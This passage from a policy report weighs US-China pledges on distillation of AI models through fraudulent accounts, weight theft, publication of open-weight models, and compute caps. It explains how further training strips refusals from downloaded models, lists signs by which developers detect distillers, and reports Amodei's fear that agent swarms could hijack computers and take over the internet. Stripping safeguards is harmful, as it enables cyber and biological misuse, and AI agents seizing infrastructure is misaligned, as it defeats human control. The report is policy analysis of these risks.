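Anthropic attributed the February total of more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it said that one network of 5,380 accounts served Moonshot, that Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts, and that Zhipu rotated through 273. It also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

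Not all these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The totals are therefore a better measure of unauthorised use of Claude than of how much the companies learned from it.

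In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

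Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the dates. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

### China's reply and what outsiders can confirm

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

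The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions about the February allegations when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. The Straits Times reports that American and Chinese regulators discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended the technique but said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, though it made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

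The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. They found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. Alibaba's researchers, for example, openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but not the use of fake accounts or Anthropic's totals. The evidence for those claims still comes mainly from the companies making the accusations, which have a commercial interest in them.

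Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The DeepSeek experiment makes the official's claim plausible because it shows that distillation can produce large gains, but the experiment cannot show what share of any company's progress came from distilling Claude or GPT.

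### What the law says now

Distillation itself is legal. The customer receives the answers, and the developer still has its model, so "theft" describes distillation less well than it describes copying weights. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, but a customer who breaks these terms is breaching a private contract. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards or false identities is fraud, whatever the customer does with the answers.

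*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese article from yam News, reports that the White House considers American laws on hacking and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale distillation. On 22 April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify the companies responsible and publish a list of them. The president could then freeze their assets, and officials would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

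*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Bessent threatened similar penalties in July, but that Washington had blacklisted nobody over distillation by mid-October. Congress has not defined the offence either. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a bill introduced on 22 October would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define "distillation attacks".

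### Three ways to write the clause

#### Leave distillation out

The simplest course is to limit the pledge to files such as weights and training code, and to state that it does not cover a model's answers. Beijing could easily accept this, and it would not restrict ordinary research. American developers would continue to rely on their own defences against copying. Anthropic, for instance, now has Claude summarise its reasoning because the full reasoning is more useful for training another model.

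The drawback for the United States is that the pledge would prohibit the method for which there is little public evidence of Chinese success, but would not cover distillation, which Chinese companies allegedly use every day. If distillation contributes as much as American officials believe, the American lead would continue to shrink even if both governments kept the pledge.

#### Ban fraudulent access or breach of terms

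A ban on breaching a developer's terms would be too broad. Companies can change their terms at any time, so an American company could create a new violation of an agreement between governments on its own. A rule based on terms would also treat small users the same as a company collecting millions of answers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that professors, students and hobbyists there use it through resellers.

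yam News reports a better test, proposed for the American bill: deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. Both parts matter, since the first protects researchers who use legitimate accounts and the second spares the student who buys a cheap login. It also fits what Chinese officials said in Chengdu, because Beijing could punish stolen cards and false identities without conceding that distillation is wrong.

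The main loophole is the trade in transcripts. Resellers known as transfer stations pass requests from China to American models, and some save the conversations and sell them to AI companies. A company that buys them has not itself committed account fraud. The drafters could prohibit knowingly buying transcripts obtained through fraudulent accounts. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that companies also buy conversations from legitimate accounts. A ban on fraud would not cover those purchases.

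Uren doubts that Washington can do much about the resellers, who charge Chinese users 70 to 90 percent less than the official price and adapt to each new barrier. Beijing has more power over the resellers that operate in China, so its cooperation could achieve something American sanctions cannot, but Beijing would have to be willing to cut off many ordinary users as well. The clause would probably make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it, which would give the American lead some protection.

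#### Ban training on a rival's answers

A ban on all training on a rival's answers would cover bought transcripts and, if companies obeyed it, do the most to protect the American lead. It would also prohibit much accepted work. It would need exceptions for distilling one's own large models into cheaper ones, as developers in both countries do, and for academic projects like the American team's use of Gemini.

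A ban would affect American companies too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Developers could also break the ban by accident, because they train on internet text, which contains many chatbot answers.

An exception for models whose developers permit distillation would solve part of this problem, but would again make the rule depend on each company's terms. Beijing also has little reason to agree to the ban, which would restrict a technique that helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation. The fraud clause protects less of the American lead, but it is the only one of the three that both offers Washington something on distillation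 and has shown any sign of being acceptable to Beijing.

### What a developer can see in its own records

Large-scale collection can show up in account activity. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The American agencies advise developers to look for accounts that are active at all hours, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit at once and coordinated groups of accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A busy company's automated software can also run all night, so none of these signs is proof by itself.

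Distillation is easier to recognize from the requests themselves. Anthropic describes receiving tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some requests ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which an ordinary customer may want occasionally but a distiller wants every time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

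Identifying who is behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A company that buys saved conversations may leave no trace of its own.

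A developer's usage records end when the answer leaves its service. They can support an accusation of fraud and systematic collection, but they cannot show that anyone trained a model on the answers, and the accuser would have to prove that under a ban on training. Distillers also spread their requests over several American companies, so each company sees only the requests it receives. The companies could compare records, but Just Security reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

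## A pledge not to publish the most capable models

Publishing a model's weights gives them to anyone who wants them, including criminals and governments that are not party to any agreement, while theft and distillation pass a model's abilities to a particular rival. Each government could pledge that nobody under its control will publish weights stolen from the other country. It could also pledge to stop its own developers from publishing their own models above some level of capability.

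Neither side would give up much by making the promise on stolen weights. The promise on a developer's own models would restrict China far more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and the leading American companies do not. It would also contradict both governments' declared policy.

### Stolen weights

A government that steals a model usually has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing the weights would give everyone else the same advantage. A government that is behind in AI might still publish them to hurt the leader, because free copies would destroy much of the developer's income and most of its lead. Criminals might publish stolen weights if the developer refused to pay a ransom.

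A short clause could forbid both governments from publishing the other side's weights and require them to have copies removed from websites and cloud services under their jurisdiction. Websites can catch exact copies by comparing uploaded files with a digital fingerprint from the developer, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint. Beijing may be receptive, since its officials talked with Chinese developers in mid-2026 about tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

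### Why nobody can take a published model back

A government can still restrict access to a closed model after its release. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and to Mythos, a more capable model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from public use (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

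No government could do the same with an open-weight model. Even if the developer deletes the official copy, everyone who has downloaded the file can still run it and pass it on. The Transpacifica newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* therefore concludes that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect.

Publication also weakens the safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, just as a thief could. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but users can weaken or remove it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing power than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only its behaviour has to change.

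In The Wire China, researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write that people with varying expertise and a limited computing budget could improve open models and direct them towards harm in biology and cyberattacks. They don't say how much money or time this would take. The American team that improved a Qwen model with 1,000 examples showed that a downloaded model can be changed with little data, but the team was teaching the model mathematics, not removing its refusals.

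Developers can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous skills out of a model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing cyber material from training was a good compromise but "not perfect". A skilled user can train the model on the missing material, and much writing about hacking is freely available.

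A published model's size may not stop criminals from using it. Few amateurs own the 25 or more H100 chips needed to hold a model with two trillion weights, but a criminal group could rent them for a few days.

### What the pledge could prevent

Hackers already use open-weight models. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It is unclear how many of these attacks a pledge would have stopped, since some of the hackers could have used another model. But open weights appeal to hackers because no company can see what they ask the model or close their accounts.

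Publishing models becomes more dangerous as they improve. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could do real harm. A third state that could never afford to train a frontier model can also download a published one, remove its refusals and adapt it for its intelligence service.

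China's commerce ministry has also warned about part of this risk. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson says non-state actors could use AI that writes malicious code to threaten China's security and "the shared security of humanity". This concern is close to Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and it gives both governments a reason for a pledge that does not depend on who is ahead.

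### American policy favours open models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. A Biden administration report had already recommended in July 2024 that Washington leave open models unrestricted. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) saw the US and Chinese governments converging on support for open models, though American companies were publishing mainly their less powerful ones.

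The discovery of Mythos's hacking abilities changed American policy on closed models but hardly changed policy on open ones. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of high-risk models before release. The White House's framework for this testing explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

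US officials are more worried about Chinese open models than about open models in general. According to Axios, they have considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered using the Entity List and issuing an official warning against Chinese models. These measures would limit the use of Chinese models in the United States but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

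### Whether China is closing its models

MacCarthy (2026), one of the two Brookings commentators, wrote on 14 July in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards "requiring its most capable AI models to be closed", but he did not cite any such rule.

The likely basis was the Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times six days earlier, that commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The passages Transpacifica quotes mention possible limits on both closed and open models, perhaps only future ones, and leave unclear whether any would take effect. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation at that point, only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars. Xi said in July that China must "encourage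 open source and openness" (Webster 2026).

The first official text came on 16 October 2026. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, according to Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The draft would require a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models.

This is still far from a duty to keep models closed. Xie and Huang (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the ministry intends to give open-source releases automatic licences, so a company can in effect publish as soon as it has filed a report. Technology that is already public is exempt. Supplying the same weights privately, for a foreign customer to run on its own computers, could require an ordinary licence. This is the wrong way round for preventing misuse, because a company could find it easier to release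 a model to the whole world than to supply it to one known customer.

The order makes more sense as industrial policy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the rules on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. Automatic licences let Chinese companies keep publishing the open models that have attracted users abroad, and Beijing learns from the required filings what they are about to publish.

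Companies have had to register such exports since 16 October, before the rule was final. A week later, IThome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported, citing a state broadcaster's social media account, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases. The public consultation ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the rules as unsettled.

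MacCarthy's claim was therefore too strong on the evidence so far. Beijing is creating a procedure that could stop publication, but it currently plans to approve open releases automatically. Thorbecke reaches much the same conclusion in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

Some Chinese companies are closing their models even without a pledge. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, and ByteDance has always kept its models closed. Thorbecke (2026) attributes Alibaba's decision to its need to recover costs and escape a price war. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, also links the weak profits of China's AI industry to publishing models. If more companies follow Alibaba, Beijing would give up less by making a pledge, but the pledge would also prevent fewer releases.

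### The case against a ban

Open weights let outside researchers test a model for as long as they like, study its internal workings and check the developer's claims. A developer could instead give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it would then decide who gets to look for the model's faults.

Open models also keep prices down and give customers a choice. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal services company Harvey among the American users of Chinese models. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models, but a ban on future releases would clearly affect legitimate businesses as well as hackers.

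China has further reasons to object. Its developers use open models to win users abroad, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Alibaba's Qwen models as widely used by developers around the world. Publication also softens the effect of American chip controls, because foreign companies that download a Chinese model supply the chips to run it. The Chinese developer would have to find those chips itself if it offered the model only as a closed service.

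For these reasons MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington against using talks on AI risks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as a hidden attempt to hold back a competitor. They also reject a trade in which China limits its open models in return for better American chips. They would accept joint technical work on making open models safer.

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper are more hopeful about joint rules. They argue that both governments want open models to flourish, and that a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models. Since anyone can inspect published weights, each country could check whether the other's models met a common standard without having to trust the other's inspectors. They propose starting with a technical working group that could later develop standards for high-risk open models and possibly red lines.

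The argument about inspection works better for ordinary standards than for a ban. An American laboratory can test a Chinese model the day it is released and show that it is too dangerous to publish, but by then thousands of people may have copied it. To prevent harm, testing has to happen before publication, when the other government cannot download the weights.

The two commentaries partly agree, since Loke and Casper also warn against using safety standards as a weapon. The main question is whether China would see the rule as aimed at dangerous abilities or at Chinese companies. A limit that applied equally to American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, would be easier to defend than one that applied only to the strongest Chinese models.

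### Three ways to limit publication

#### A permanent ban above a threshold

The simplest rule would forbid publication of any model above a certain level of capability, but that level is hard to measure. China's draft catalogue contains three possible tests, and a model that meets any one of them would need a licence. One test counts the floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train the model. The information on Chinese models comes from ChinaTalk, which used estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

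| Test in the Chinese draft | Chinese models that meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10^26 FLOP of training | none released by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | misses large models that need little computing power |
| at least 2 trillion weights | four since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 | a developer can stay just below the limit |
| among the world's top ten at the time of export | depends on the ranking | the draft names no ranking body, and one narrow category is enough |

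The first two tests give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, but its name indicates that only about 95 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations (FLOP) per active weight per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would easily exceed the limit on weights, but its training would have used less than a quarter of the limit on computing power.

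A fixed size limit would also quickly become outdated. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, so a limit of 2 trillion may soon cover ordinary models. IThome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from its list of export-controlled technologies. An agreement between two governments would need a similar revision clause, with a deadline, because otherwise either side could block every change.

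None of these numbers measures danger directly. They work best as a trigger for closer examination, while the ban would depend on what the model can do. Technical staff from both countries could propose the trigger and review it every six months, but the governments would have to approve it because it would determine which companies may publish. The trigger would also have to be set above the capabilities of existing open models, since withholding another equally capable model would achieve little.

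#### A delay between closed use and publication

Developers could instead offer a new model as a closed service first and publish it after a fixed period. The delay would give others time to repair the weaknesses the model can exploit. Z.ai did something similar in August 2026, when it reviewed its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos for similar defensive work, but has not published the model.

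Open models already trail closed ones by a few months. If the gap were four months and the agreement added a six-month delay, the public could download a model with a given ability about ten months after that ability first appeared in a closed model. Chinese companies could still publish, which would preserve much of their strategy, but their models would be older and less attractive by the time they came out.

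For the rule to work, each government would have to record when closed use began and make sure defenders used the time. The closed period should start only when defenders get full access to the model's relevant abilities, because a heavily filtered service might not show them what to repair. A delay helps much more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A software company can fix a flaw within weeks, but nobody can make a population immune to a new disease in six months. The agreement would therefore need a power to stop publication altogether if a danger emerged during the closed period that more time would not solve.

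#### Testing before publication

The third option would allow publication of any model that passed agreed tests. MacCarthy proposes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and authorised auditors would apply them. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed the tests before hosting them.

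The auditors would have to test modified versions of the model as well as the one the developer intends to publish. Anyone can remove a published model's refusals, so the auditors should try to remove them and then measure what the model can do. They should also retrain it on any dangerous material the developer left out, using about as much money and skill as a capable criminal group might have. If they measured only refusals, they would approve a model that a user could make dangerous soon after downloading it.

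Both countries already have some of the necessary institutions. China requires providers of public AI services that can influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with its internet regulator. By the end of 2025, it had accepted filings for 748 generative AI services, according to China Policy. These reviews focus on content, but MacCarthy thinks Beijing could easily adapt them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behaviour.

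American certification could still look like the pressure that MacCarthy and Schonander warn against, especially if the US wrote the tests alone. Certification would be more acceptable if both countries agreed on which abilities are dangerous, and each tested its own developers' models and shared enough results for the other to check its methods.

Testing should be the main rule because it is the only option based on the harm a model could do. The drafters could add a delay for models whose cyber abilities defenders can prepare for, and ban publication only for models that fail the tests. Beijing could enforce such a rule by reviewing models above the agreed threshold instead of licensing them automatically. Washington would need new authority or would have to extend the export controls it used against Anthropic, and either step would sharply change its policy on open models.

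### Developers in other countries

A pledge between the US and China would not bind developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, and could even help them. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the consultant Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that governments and companies would explore alternatives, including Mistral, Cohere and Chinese open models. If the best Chinese models were no longer open, customers who wanted to run a model on their own computers would have more reason to pay Mistral to build one, and governments more reason to subsidise it.

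A pledge enforced by both governments would at first keep most of its benefit, even if developers in other countries remained free to publish. Transpacifica wrote in July 2026 that Chinese developers supplied practically all the world's up-to-date open language models, so the pledge would cover nearly all the models likely to cross a high threshold in the near future. The benefit would shrink as developers in other countries caught up. If one of them published a model of the same strength a year later, even a permanent ban in the US and China would have given defenders only one extra year.

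Developers might also move abroad to escape the rule. The Chinese start-up Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing still had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk reads the draft catalogue as making such control permanent, so that a company could not escape Chinese rules by moving its headquarters. A publication pledge should likewise apply to models trained in either country, wherever the developer has its offices.

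Private transfers create another gap in the pledge. According to Xie and Huang, China plans to make technology exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it has promoted. If a Chinese developer gave its model weights to a partner in a member country, the partner could publish them without breaking any promise of its own. Each government would have to require its developers to forbid publication in their contracts with partners and to stop supplying partners who ignored the ban.

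The two governments could put some pressure on other countries. If American hosting sites had to refuse untested models from every country, models from the French company Mistral would have to pass the tests too, though people could still share the files elsewhere. Washington could also attach publication rules to exports of advanced chips. But France and other governments would resent rules written without them, and those that already worry about depending on American models would have another reason to build their own. Inviting them to help write the tests would probably protect more of the pledge's benefit than threatening their supply of chips.

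## A pledge not to build the compute to match the frontier

Pledges on theft, distillation and publication would make it harder for China to acquire American abilities cheaply. China could still catch up by assembling enough computing power to train equally good models itself. Under a pledge on compute, the country that is behind would promise not to build or rent the computing power it needs to match the leading closed models. That country would be giving up a great deal, because the pledge would limit what it may do with its own money, engineers and factories.

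### How the follower's promise gives the leader time

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and want to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which the industry calls pacing. If Chinese companies maintain their speed, the Americans can give up a total of nine months before the Chinese catch up. If China promises not to close the gap, the Americans can go slowly for as long as China keeps its promise.

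Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long wanted to use part of the American lead in AI to make the technology safe. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested using six months of a hypothetical two-year lead this way. He turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). By then AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by hijacking other people's computers.

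Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then try to coordinate with China. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he does not want to stop training them.

A year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so the companies cannot gain that much time just by using up the lead. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too.

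Amodei relies mainly on widening the lead. He wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to smuggling and to Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection of model weights. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

He also describes several levels of agreement with China. The most limited is a ban on certain dangerous uses, followed by joint testing standards and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and then a broad slowdown. He thinks a broad slowdown would be much harder because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. In his view, any agreement needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not give either side a decisive military advantage. A Chinese pledge on compute would limit China's compute by agreement, whereas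 Amodei hopes to limit it mainly through export controls.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, is mostly about American law. He again calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still wants Washington to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls in the essay and argues that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

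Precautions can quickly use up a lead. Under one of the new proposals, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. A company that trained two such models a year could lose up to six months annually to 90-day waits, and at that rate a nine-month lead would be gone in a year and a half. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

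### How large the lead is

Most measurements put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding of about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on scores across dozens of tests. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

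Epoch's figure depends on when companies release their models. American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this is its author's personal estimate.

An average over many tests also hides large differences between tasks. Kumari cites data showing that several Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks on one measurement platform, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models remain better at the most complex tasks. The gap may therefore be large for a laboratory trying to automate AI research and absent for a company that needs routine software.

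The American lead would probably be longer if China had to rely on its own resources. IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, though it has elsewhere put the figure at ten times. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap.

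These figures let us roughly convert computing power into time. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, a fourfold advantage is worth six and a half, because four times four is 16. Distillation therefore helps China about as much as quadrupling its computing power would. If China did both, most of the American lead could disappear, although distillation yields less as the student model's ability approaches the teacher's. There is little evidence behind the estimate, and if the advantage is tenfold rather than 16-fold, the same method gives about 11 months.

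If Chinese developers depend so heavily on following American ones, ChinaTalk concludes, they will slow down when the Americans do, which weakens the case for any pledge. If an American company held back each model for an extra six months, its Chinese rivals would also have to wait six months longer to train on that model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate its companies without a deal.

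This argument is stronger for delays in releasing models than for delays in building them. It also depends on distillers continuing to get past American developers' defences. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newest measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasted, the American lead would grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less and a limit on Chinese compute would matter more.

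### The objection that China would stay second

Beijing sees a promise not to catch up very differently. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and keep China out of AI governance. Some Chinese researchers share this suspicion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

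The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. These aims are compatible for an American, since a wider lead leaves more room for caution, but for a Chinese official they mean that China must accept a growing disadvantage while the Americans decide how to use the extra time.

The newspaper describes a game-theory model of a race between two countries in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower is no longer tempted to sprint once it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not remove the temptation. If that is right, China would keep a pledge on compute only if its leaders themselves feared losing control of AI.

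Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions what a lead means, since a country can be ahead in model scores and behind in robots, manufacturing or cyber defence. He also warns that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, according to which Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

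These objections are strongest against a permanent limit that binds only China. A pledge lasting two or three years, alongside American limits, would be easier to defend as a safety measure. China would still have to trust the United States not to use that time to build a lead that China could not close.

### Four ways to write the limit

#### A cap on each training run

The drafters could limit the FLOP used to train a single model. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, would therefore occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

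The best-developed draft with such a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose staff consider superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limits would apply to everyone, including the United States, potentially for decades.

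The limits are low for several reasons. Nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Some quite capable models needed only a few times 10^24 FLOP, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Better training methods will also make future models trained with the same compute more capable.

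At the speed in the example above, 290 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, in 100 days. To make secret training harder, the draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in about 18 days, so someone using only these chips could break the approval rule but would have great difficulty breaking the ban.

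A fixed compute cap limits developers less as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs a third of the computing power to get the same result a year later. The table shows what happens to a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at that rate and at twice that rate.

| | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| What the cap allows after one year, in FLOP at the original efficiency | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 |
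| What it allows after two years | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| Cap that would hold abilities steady after two years | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

MIRI's much lower limit would also become less effective over time. After two years at the faster rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than the largest Chinese training run known in October 2026. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods. That would be far more intrusive than a limit on chips, because it would cover work that a few people can do with modest equipment.

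Without such restrictions, the two governments would have to lower the cap regularly, and they would probably disagree about how fast methods were improving. They would also have to define a training run. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, call it finished and start a new run from the same weights. The compute count should include every stage of training that went into the weights, and the training of any larger model whose answers the developer used as training data.

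#### A cap on computing clusters

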